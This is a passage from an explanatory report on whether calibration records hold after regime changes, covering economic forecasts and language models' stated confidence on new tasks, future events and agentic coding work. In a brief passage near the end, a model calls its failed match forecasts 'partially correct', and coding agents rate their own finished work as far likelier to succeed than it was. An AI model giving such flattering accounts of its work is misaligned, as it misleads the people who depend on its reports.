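| Late 2011 to 2019 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Mid-2020 to 2023 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.54 |

The committee did slightly better than both surveys in each period, perhaps only because it makes its projections a few weeks later, with more data. Someone who chose it over the surveys in 2019 would have got the more accurate forecasts, but would have been badly wrong to expect errors of a quarter of a point.

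The Bank of England had a similar experience. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares its forecasts with outcomes from 2015 to 2025. The figures are root mean squared errors (RMSEs) in percentage points for forecasts one year ahead.

| | 2015–19 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| GDP growth | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wage growth | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 0.7 |

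Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank estimates that later rises in energy prices account for about half of that gap, and other global factors for most of the rest. It has more trouble explaining why inflation then stayed high for so long. The accuracy of unemployment forecasts hardly changed one year ahead, and three years ahead their RMSE fell from 1.1 to 0.5 points. As in the United States after 2008, how much accuracy fell depended on which variable the shock hit.

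The Bank also compared its forecasts with those from three statistical and economic models, using only data available at the time, and from a survey of outside forecasters. It concluded that none would have outperformed its own forecasts over the decade, except on particular variables. A simple model that predicts unemployment from its own recent values had errors about 20% smaller than the Bank's one year ahead. The Bank's main economic model, run without staff judgment, had errors about 10% smaller for inflation two and three years ahead, but the Bank had improved that model's treatment of energy after the shock.

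This result is reassuring about the Bank's competence and suggests that much of the decline in accuracy came from a more volatile economy. It is less useful for deciding whether a forecaster's record relative to others carries over, because the comparison pools the whole decade and squaring the errors gives the recent years most of the weight. At an RMSE of 3.7 points, a typical year after 2021 counts as much as 38 years at 0.6 points. To find out whether the best forecaster before the pandemic was still the best afterwards, the Bank would have to rank the forecasters separately in each period.

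The Chicago Fed found that households' forecasts of inflation over the next year were significantly less accurate than those of professional forecasters before the pandemic, but more accurate in 2020–24. When the pandemic began, households started to expect higher inflation, while professionals expected lower inflation. Households also expected high inflation to last. Professionals regained their lead in the first half of 2023.

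Households usually expect more inflation than professionals do, so their forecasts would look more accurate in any surge. The Chicago Fed found that this tendency did not fully explain their advantage. Even so, nobody could have known from their record in the 2010s that households would be the better forecasters.

These comparisons probably differ because of how the forecasters work. Policymakers and professional economists use similar data and theories, so the same shocks upset both groups' forecasts and their ranking barely moves. Households use different information and are strongly influenced by food and petrol prices. Their errors therefore have different causes, and a new regime can make their forecasts more accurate while making the professionals' less accurate. A stable ranking among similar forecasters is thus easy to achieve and is little evidence of how they would compare with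 a very different one.

### The professionals' stated probabilities

An RMSE describes the errors of single-number forecasts. Since 1968, economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters have also given probabilities, such as the chance that inflation will be between 2% and 3%, and these can be checked directly for calibration.

*Evaluating Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Diebold, Tay and Wallis, 1997) checks forecasts by finding where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of inflation at or below the figure that occurred, the outcome gets the value 0.30. For a calibrated forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values that bunch in the middle mean the forecasts were too wide, and values that pile up at both ends mean they were too narrow. If most values are near 1, inflation was usually higher than expected.

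The economists' probabilities failed this check. They generally gave too much probability to a large fall in inflation relative to expectations. In the later years of the sample, which ended in the 1990s, they gave too much probability to large surprises in either direction. Economists who had lived through the volatile 1970s were still allowing for large shocks after the economy had become calmer. A surprise in one direction also tended to be followed by another in the same direction, although the forecasters eventually adapted.

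As with adaptive conformal ranges, good average coverage over a long record can hide such changes. In *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013) developed tests that can detect miscalibration even when it affects only part of a record, and applied them to the same survey. Their approach suits the survey's history better than judging its probabilities as calibrated or miscalibrated overall.

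### Detecting a breakdown

Economists have also built a formal test of whether a model has stopped working. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as a forecasting performance significantly worse than the model's fit to the data used to estimate it. For each new forecast they calculate a surprise loss. With squared errors, it is:

surprise loss = squared error of the new forecast − average squared error in the estimation data

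If nothing has changed, the surprise losses should average only slightly above zero, because a model usually fits the data it was estimated on better than new data. Suppose a model's squared errors averaged 0.25 in the estimation data and 1.00 on new cases. The average surprise loss is then 0.75. If its standard error is 0.30, the average is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence of a breakdown.

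Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to US inflation forecasts based on the Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is low. They found a breakdown and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. A forecaster might be able to use such links to anticipate the next breakdown. Without them, the test can detect a breakdown only after enough bad forecasts have come in.

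It might seem simpler to look for a change in the economy's underlying relations and discard the record when one appears. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, explains why this does not work: breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. A small model illustrates both halves of the claim:

inflation = 2 + b × (strength of demand) + random shock

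Suppose b is 0.2, the strength of demand varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A forecaster who knows all this and can observe demand has a typical error of 0.5 points. If b doubles to 0.4 and she does not notice, her typical error rises only to √(0.5² + (0.2 × 0.5)²), or 0.51 points. If instead b stays at 0.2, as she believes, but the shocks become twice as large, her typical error doubles to 1 point and her old ranges are far too narrow.

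Rossi therefore advises against using tests for parameter breaks to judge forecasts, and recommends measuring their performance directly over limited periods. The presence or absence of evidence for such a break (concept shift, in classifier terms) does not by itself show whether a record still holds.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations between economic variables may fail when policy changes. These relations reflect people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do, and a change in policy changes those expectations. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

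Suppose only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, because firms hire more workers when prices rise faster than everyone had planned for:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years people expect 2% inflation, and the actual rate varies between 0% and 4%. A forecaster who has never thought about expectations finds that unemployment is half a point lower for every extra point of inflation, and her forecasts are perfect. The government then decides to hold inflation at 6%, so she predicts that unemployment will fall to 3%. Once people come to expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%.

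The equation was true throughout. The economic forecaster went wrong because she had not measured the variable that changed, like a weather forecaster who saw clouds but had no barometer. Unlike air pressure, however, that variable responds to a government's plans, so a policy based on her record makes the record misleading.

The critique shows that a forecasting record earned under one policy may not hold under another, but not whether it will fail or by how much. It also explains only part of the 2021 forecast errors. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new strategy that tolerated inflation moderately above 2% for a time, which could have changed how people set prices. But the Bank of England made large errors without a similar change, and it cites a review by the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, which found that accuracy had deteriorated to a similar extent at other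 major central banks. Common shocks to energy and supply chains explain that pattern more easily than the Federal Reserve's change of strategy does.

### Could the 1970s have predicted 2021?

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, argues that forecasters already had the experience they needed from the high inflation of the 1970s, but gave it too little weight. Most models learn mainly from the four decades of stable inflation before the pandemic, so the 1970s barely affect them. The storm model had a more extreme version of this problem because it was trained without strong cyclones.

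Stevanović started with a standard model that predicts inflation from its own recent values and recent errors. Using data up to December 2020, it forecast inflation of about 3.5% for 2021, while the actual average was 6.93%. Stevanović then tried three corrections:

- adding the errors that the model had made in 1978 and 1979 to its new forecasts;
- re-estimating the model on data from 1973 to 1980 alone;
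- giving more weight to past periods in which oil prices had grown at a similar rate.

The first correction produced a forecast of 6.83%, and the others also closed much of the gap. None of them made the model more complex, which supports Stevanović's view that the problem was the choice of data. The corrections also helped with eight other US price indexes, but this adds limited evidence because the same surge drove all the indexes that year.

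Survey data fit the argument too. Before the pandemic, the median American over 60 usually expected about half a point more inflation over the next year than the median American under 40. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the inflation figures, the older group expected 4.0% and the younger group 3.0%. The gap widened to almost 2 points by the middle of the year and had nearly vanished by 2024, after younger people had experienced high inflation themselves.

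A further experiment prompted two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, to forecast inflation as either an experienced economist or a young one. The experienced persona's forecasts were higher at first, and the gap narrowed as more data came in. Both models' training data may have covered the 2021 surge. Stevanović assumes that this would raise both personas' forecasts equally and so cancel out of the difference. That assumption is doubtful, because the training data may also have included the common comparison between 2021 and the 1970s, which could affect the experienced persona's forecasts more than the young one's.

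Hindsight is also a problem for the main result. Stevanović replies that the warning signs were visible by December 2020, when supply chains were under unprecedented pressure, commodity prices were rising and monetary policy was loose. These signs make the 1970s a reasonable comparison, and forecasters could have used it to justify a much wider range, but they don't show that forecasters should have based their central forecast on it. Forecasters would also have had to choose which years of the 1970s to use, and the size of the correction depends on that choice. A forecast within 0.1 points of the outcome is weak evidence for the method if the researcher knew the outcome when designing it.

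The main exercise also ends after 12 months. Inflation in the 1970s was persistent, while core inflation in the United States fell from 4.7% in 2022 to 3.1% in 2023. A forecaster who kept using the 1970s as a guide might have gone on to predict too much inflation. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect this error, because people in the 1970s had much less confidence that the central bank would bring inflation down.

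A fairer test would fix a rule for choosing past episodes, apply it to every year since about 1990, and count false alarms as well as successes. The year 2010 would be a difficult case. Interest rates were near zero, the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a huge scale, commodity prices were rising fast, and some economists warned that high inflation would return. Supply chains were under less strain than in 2020, but a rule based mainly on money and commodities would have predicted high inflation. Core inflation then stayed at roughly 1% to 2% for the next ten years.

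## Whether language models' stated confidence holds on new tasks and events

A forecaster of annual inflation gets only one outcome a year to check forecasts against. A language model can answer thousands of questions with known answers in a day, so its developers can build a large calibration record quickly. But people use the model for subjects and tasks that the record does not cover, and developers replace the model every few months.

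### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to end its answer with a number from 0 to 100. The model writes that number just as it writes the rest of its answer. Unless its training has rewarded accurate numbers, little makes the number match how often such answers are right.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Analysts combine the probabilities of the tokens it chose, usually by taking their geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, the result is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3), or about 76%. The result reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, a model that is equally likely to begin with "Paris" or "The capital" will give neither opening a high probability,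 even if it is sure of the city.

Analysts can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If 8 out of 10 answers to a sum are 42, the confidence in 42 is 80%. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Finally, analysts can train a predictor on past answers marked right or wrong. It often uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while answering. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built such predictors for three small open models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task, a predictor based on activations ranked attempts by likelihood of success better than one based on token probabilities. They trained and tested each predictor on the same kind of task, so the results do not show how well it would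 work on a different kind.

These four methods measure different things, so the same set of answers can have a different calibration record under each. A good record for one method is little evidence about the others, even before the tasks or events change.

### Updates as regime changes

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. On new kinds of task, the predictions still helped to separate questions the models could answer from those they could not, but they were less well calibrated.

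OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that calibration could also fail when the questions stayed the same. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, GPT-4's probabilities for its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy. Post-training made the match worse. Updating a model can therefore be a regime change, like the weather-model upgrades that make old statistical corrections wrong.

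*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports newer measurements from two Cohere models trained on maths problems. One version of the training rewarded only right answers. It raised the larger, 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 54% to 60%. But the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the same questions rose from 0.248 to 0.400. Its AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.50, the value for guessing, so its stated confidence no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

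Some model updates harm calibration less. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained predictors on the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while the model was still learning maths. They then applied predictors from one stage of that training to the model at other stages. ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119, and AUC between 0.87 and 0.89. The predictors worked less consistently on a version that had learned to add reasoning about its own confidence, probably because this changed the activations more.

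### From maths to other subjects

Ni and colleagues also tested a change of subject. They trained on about 40,000 maths problems, then measured confidence on five sets of maths questions and five sets of factual questions. Qwen3-8B got 64% of the maths questions right but 31% of the factual ones. The table compares several sources of confidence, including CoCal, the researchers' own predictor. The ECE in the CoCal row comes from one version of the predictor and the AUC from another.

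| Source of confidence | ECE, maths | ECE, factual | AUC, maths | AUC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.339 | 0.612 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Token probabilities | 0.172 | 0.559 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Model trained to state its confidence | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The last two methods had almost the same ECE on maths, so that measure gave little reason to choose one over the other. On factual questions, CoCal's average error hardly changed, while the other method's more than tripled. CoCal's error still varied between the factual sets. It was below 0.04 on two of them but 0.143 on another, where its average confidence was 44% and 57% of the answers were right. CoCal also needs access to the model's activations, which companies do not usually give to their customers.

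In CALIBER, the model states its confidence once before it starts thinking and again after it has answered. Finlay and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the first number to its success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second to whether that particular answer was right. The second reward is 1 minus the answer's Brier score. They trained on 30,000 maths problems and then tested the models, without further training, on GPQA and on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table gives the ECE of the second number, or of the only number for methods in which the model states its confidence once.

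| | Maths (training task) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, rewarded only for right answers | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B model, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B model, rewarded only for right answers | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B model, confidence stated only before thinking | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| 30B model, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

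CALIBER beat ordinary training on every test, but that is a low standard. On SimpleQA, both models got only about 5% of the questions right. The smaller model's ECE was 0.296, far better than the 0.789 from ordinary training, but its Brier score of 0.163 was worse than the 0.048 it would have scored by stating 5% confidence every time. On GPQA it also did slightly worse than a constant forecast equal to its accuracy (0.246 against 0.236). This comparison is demanding, because a user facing new questions would not know the model's accuracy in advance. The larger model beat the constant forecast on GPQA and TriviaQA, and its calibration on GPQA was about as good as on the maths it had trained on.

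The two methods with almost identical ECEs on maths, 0.023 and 0.022, are a real example of what the two models that always forecast 50% illustrated. The first method had an AUC of 0.51, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It stated a confidence close to its average accuracy, 83%, whatever the question. On GPQA, where it got 61% right, its ECE rose to 0.190. CALIBER, the second method, had an AUC of 0.80 on maths, so a user who checked discrimination as well as calibration could have told the two apart. However, a good AUC doesn't guarantee that calibration will hold on new tasks. The model that Ni and colleagues trained to state its confidence had an AUC of 0.86 on maths and still became badly overconfident on factual questions.

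Finlay and colleagues chose the best version of each method using the same maths questions on which they report results. The maths figures are therefore slightly too favourable, which makes the deterioration on other subjects look slightly worse than it was.

Both CoCal and CALIBER learn from answers marked right or wrong. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use unmarked answers instead. For each practice question, they generate two answers and record only whether the answers agree. A single pair gives little information, but over hundreds of questions the share of pairs that agree shows how consistent the model usually is at each level of a confidence score. They fit a rising curve to these results and use it to convert the score for a new answer into a probability, so the model needs to answer each new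 question only once.

They tried this with nine reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. The score is the raw token probability in one version and comes from a predictor trained on the model's activations in another. The table gives the average ECE when the practice questions came from the same dataset as the test questions and when they came from a different one.

| | Maths, same dataset | Maths, different dataset | General questions, same dataset | General questions, different dataset |
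|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Trained predictor, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers to each test question | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Correcting the token probabilities more than halved their error with familiar maths questions but increased it with practice questions from the other maths dataset. Temperature scaling similarly worsened the calibration of some image classifiers. The trained predictor held up better, though its advantage over uncorrected token probabilities nearly disappeared on maths.

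The bottom row barely changes because that method uses no practice questions, so it has no correction learned from them that could fail on new ones. It needs 100 answers to every question, and it works only where agreement among the answers is a good sign that they are right. In Ni and colleagues' test, where the subject changed completely, the error of a ten-answer version rose from 0.129 to 0.322.

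### Events after the training cutoff

A model may have seen the answers to old questions during training, so researchers ask it about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, provide many such questions with clear outcomes.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the American exchange Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120, and the other four had errors between 0.284 and 0.395. GPT-5.2, running with extended reasoning, had the highest. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster would get by giving the base rate for every question.

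The way the prompt asked for confidence makes the comparison between models doubtful. Each model was told to answer "yes" or "no" and then state its confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answers "no" should give a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it almost certainly stated its confidence in its own answer instead. The scoring therefore treated a confident, correct "no" as a large error. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Claude answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 numbers below 50, so its score is more credible.

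Other figures in the study largely avoid this problem and still show overconfidence. GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80%, but only 65% of its answers were right. Among answers given with more than 90% confidence, the five models' error rates ranged from 15% to 32%, with Claude at 21%. These errors are serious, but much smaller than the 62-point gap Nel reports for GPT-5.2's most confident forecasts.

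In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) used 3,000 questions from another market, Polymarket. The models received only the question and could not search for information. On questions resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always stating the base rate. Newer models did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

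Li and colleagues describe these questions as coming after the models' cutoffs, but they list cutoffs later than June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, including January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. The fourth, Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score, so leaked outcomes probably do not explain the models' small advantage over the base rate.

Its average also hid large differences between topics. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and 0.208. The contrast may be partly due to chance, since there were only 34 questions on geopolitics, but a user could not safely assume that the newer model would match the older one's record on a topic. The models' errors were also more correlated on the later questions than on the earlier ones, averaging 0.62 against 0.42. As with economic forecasters, agreement among models is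 weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

The 2026 football World Cup provided a cleaner test. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches about a day before each began. The models could search the web. Their ECEs, calculated from the outcome each model gave the highest probability, ranged from 0.068 to 0.116. All four models were underconfident.

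Chance could account for much of this. In a group of 20 matches where the favourite has a 60% chance, the observed frequency typically differs from 60% by about 11 points. The favourites also did unusually well in this tournament. Those with about a 62% chance according to betting odds won 78% of their matches, so anyone who followed the odds would have looked underconfident.

The models' probabilities had a correlation of between 0.97 and 0.99 with those implied by the betting odds, and no model had a better Brier score than the betting market. Their good calibration therefore largely reflected the market's. It is weak evidence of how well they would predict an event that nobody is betting on, such as whether a new factory will open on schedule.

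### Agents that judge their own work

An agent carries out a task through many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. An agent's record on short questions may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable its confidence is in such work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the files but not run the code.

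| | Actual success | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted from the finished work | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work did not help the agents distinguish successes from failures. The AUC was 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished work and 0.53 to 0.64 for estimates made before the attempt, although with 100 tasks these differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent that had only read the task gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. Another agent saw the completed code and gave an 82% chance, but the code failed.

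While the work was in progress, Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. Consulting several models would not have helped either. Before the attempts, the three models predicted the same result, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

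Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it did so by cutting confidence almost equally on good and bad work. Platt scaling, the two-number correction of log-odds, lowered the same model's ECE to 0.01, but it requires known outcomes and leaves the AUC at 0.58. The corrected estimates would have the right average but would be little help in deciding which attempts to trust.

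In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried to train an agent to be calibrated. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, performs simulated household tasks in text and states at every step its chance of eventually succeeding. Hathidara scored each stated chance against the final result. Four versions of the training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

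Most of that improvement came from learning the base rate. The agent completed about a fifth of its tasks, but failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Training also improved the agent's forecasts of which tasks it would fail, with AUC on the first three steps of each attempt rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It did not improve the agent's ability to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

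Hathidara also obtained good results in a second simulated environment after retraining the agent there. This shows that the method works in more than one environment, but not whether confidence learned in one is reliable in another. An agent that has mostly learned one environment's low success rate would be underconfident in an easier one.

### An outside predictor on new agents

A user can have a separate program monitor an agent instead of asking the agent about its own work. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined a predictor that reads the record of an agent's actions and stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. The data were 4,989 attempts by ten agents at 500 programming tasks. Cao trained the predictor on nine of the agents and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each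 agent.

Predictions of success carried over well on average, with a mean confidence of 97% and 95% correct. Predictions of failure were less reliable, with a mean confidence of 96% and 85% correct. Much of that 11-point gap came from differences in how often the agents succeed. It narrowed to 4 points when Cao corrected the probabilities for each new agent's success rate. A user could not make that correction in advance, because Cao took the rates from the new agents' actual results.

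The remaining errors were concentrated in a few agents. When the predictor was about 97% confident that GPT-5 mini would succeed, the agent succeeded 78% of the time. This error, and a smaller one in predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6, persisted when Cao varied the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold. Neither clearly reappeared on a second set of tasks, where the predictor never became confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini. The good average is therefore a poor guide for someone adopting a new agent, because they cannot know beforehand whether it will be one of the exceptions.

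### Novel research and the newest models

Most of these tests used small open models or frontier models from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some evidence about newer models comes from a test that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in a newsletter. An agent must work out the thermal properties of an unknown material and report each one with a 95% range. It gets one set of measurements, can design four more experiments, and has a simulator of how heat flows through the sample. Unknown to the agent, the simulator may leave out part of the real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides.

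This is a direct test of confidence when the rules behind a forecast are wrong. With physics missing from the simulator, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting. The result suggests that the strongest models can sometimes notice that a tool no longer fits the case. It comes from one narrow kind of problem, and it also shows that changing a model's settings can affect its reliability.

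Researchers also asked frontier agents to do a more open-ended task, answering the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. One recurring fault was poor judgement about what counts as publishable research, a failure of self-assessment that doesn't yield a calibration error. This failure matters because users of research agents usually read a report that gives no probabilities for its conclusions.

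Models also differ in how readily they label their failed forecasts as incorrect. After each World Cup match, Ding and colleagues told the models the score and asked them to assess their forecasts. When the outcome it had rated most likely did not happen, Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time. ChatGPT did so only 36% of the time and usually chose "partially correct". Gemini also had the worst Brier score of the four models, so labelling more failed forecasts as incorrect was not a sign of better forecasting.

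### Which part of the record travels

The level of a model's stated confidence usually stops matching its accuracy on harder questions, because confidence falls less than accuracy. When Ni and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-8B to state its confidence as a number, its accuracy was 29 points lower on factual questions than on maths, but its average confidence was only 7 points lower. CALIBER's smaller model adjusted its confidence better, but still not enough. Its accuracy fell by 73 points between maths and SimpleQA, while its average confidence fell by at least 40. Confidence can sometimes keep matching accuracy, as CoCal and the larger CALIBER model show, but other methods with equally good records on maths failed the same tests.

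The ranking of answers by confidence holds up better on new tasks than the probabilities themselves, though it weakens. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, AUC lost roughly a third to a half of its margin over guessing. For CALIBER's larger model, AUC fell from 0.80 on maths to 0.73 on GPQA and 0.67 on SimpleQA, but rose to 0.86 on TriviaQA. A user with too few outcomes to correct the probabilities could still use them to decide which answers to check first.

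The ranking of competing methods is less reliable. Zollo and colleagues' corrected token probabilities had a lower ECE than their trained predictor on familiar questions (0.069 against 0.083, averaged over all tasks), but a higher ECE after the questions changed (0.134 against 0.110).

Agents' confidence in their judgments of long programming tasks was unreliable even before any change in tasks. Their overall level of confidence was off by 34 to 55 points when they reviewed finished work, and their ranking of which tasks had succeeded was close to guessing. A few dozen known outcomes could correct most of the error in level, but no recalibration that preserves the order of the estimates can fix the ranking.

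## Relying on an AI system's stated confidence in a new, high-stakes case

A user can correct an agent's overall level of confidence using a few dozen known outcomes, but in a new kind of emergency there are no known outcomes to use. Suppose attackers have damaged the software that controls a regional electricity grid, using a method nobody has seen before. An AI system writes a repair and states a 99% chance that engineers can install it without causing a blackout. The grid company has to decide how far to trust that number.

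### The argument from record to trust

The argument for taking the number at face value has two premises:

- **Record.** About 99% of the answers that the system gave with 99% confidence were right.
- **Likeness.** The new case is relevantly like those past cases.

It follows that the repair has about a 99% chance of working. Philosophers call this kind of inference a statistical syllogism. If 99% of a factory's fuses work and this fuse came from that factory, it probably works. But further information can defeat the inference. For example, someone who sees a scorch mark on the fuse should stop relying on the factory's average.

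Showing that a system's stated confidence has been reliable takes more data than people might expect. Even a system that has never made a mistake at 99% confidence needs 299 right answers before the 95% upper bound on its error rate falls to 1%. Still, a developer can collect that many in an afternoon. It is harder to show that the new case resembles those in the record, partly because people don't choose at random which cases to bring to the system. If engineers handle routine repairs themselves and consult the system only about strange ones, the fact that they are consulting it is evidence that the new case differs from those in the record.

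### The reference-class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and the system may have a different record in each. Here is an invented record for the grid repair, counting only answers the system gave with about 99% confidence.

| Class of past cases | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20,000 | 19,800 | 99% |
| Software repairs | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% |
| Repairs to control systems while they run | 40 | 36 | 90% |
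| Repairs to a running grid after this kind of attack | 0 | | |

Every row describes the same system accurately, and the new repair belongs to all four classes. Deciding which share applies to it is an example of the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach (1949), in *The Theory of Probability*, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice rules out the last row but does not specify how reliable the statistics must be. With 36 right answers out of 40, the system's true success rate on running control systems could plausibly be from 77% to 96%.

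Two classes can also overlap without one containing the other. If the developer updated the system last month, the repair also belongs to the class of answers from the new version. If that version has never repaired a running control system, the company has to choose between the new version's record on other tasks and earlier versions' record on this kind of repair.

More outcomes would make each row more precise, but choosing a row takes some knowledge of why the system goes wrong, so the likeness premise is a claim about causes. If engineers traced the AI's four failures on running control systems to delays between commands, and the grid has similar delays, they should use the 90% figure. If all four involved a brand of equipment that the grid doesn't have, the 97% figure is a better guide.

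### How doubt changes the number

A company that is unsure whether the record applies can average over the two possibilities. Let c be the stated confidence, q the chance that the record does not apply, and r the system's reliability if it does not:

chance that the answer is right = (1 − q) × c + q × r

If c is 99%, q is 10% and r is 60%, the result is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. The chance of error rises from 1% to 4.9%. The table gives the chance of error for other values of q and r, with stated confidence still at 99%.

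| Chance that the record does not apply | Reliability outside the record: 90% | 60% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |

Higher stated confidence barely lowers the chance of error. If the system stated 99.99% confidence instead of 99%, the chance of error in the main example would fall only from 4.9% to 4.0%, because four percentage points of that risk come from the possibility that the record does not apply.

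Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound, but the argument may contain a flawed theory, a flawed model or an arithmetic error. They used the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist put the odds of such a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the risk is about 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but it is 10²⁸ times the stated figure. A flaw in an argument for safety does not make disaster likely, so an AI system's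 reliability outside its calibration record matters as much as the chance that the new case falls outside that record.

The company can't get q or r from the ordinary record. A source that has stayed calibrated through five regime changes could still have a 45% chance of failing at the next. Coding agents that reviewed their own finished work were right far less often than they predicted, so 60% may be too high for r. The company should try a range of values for both and see whether its decision changes.

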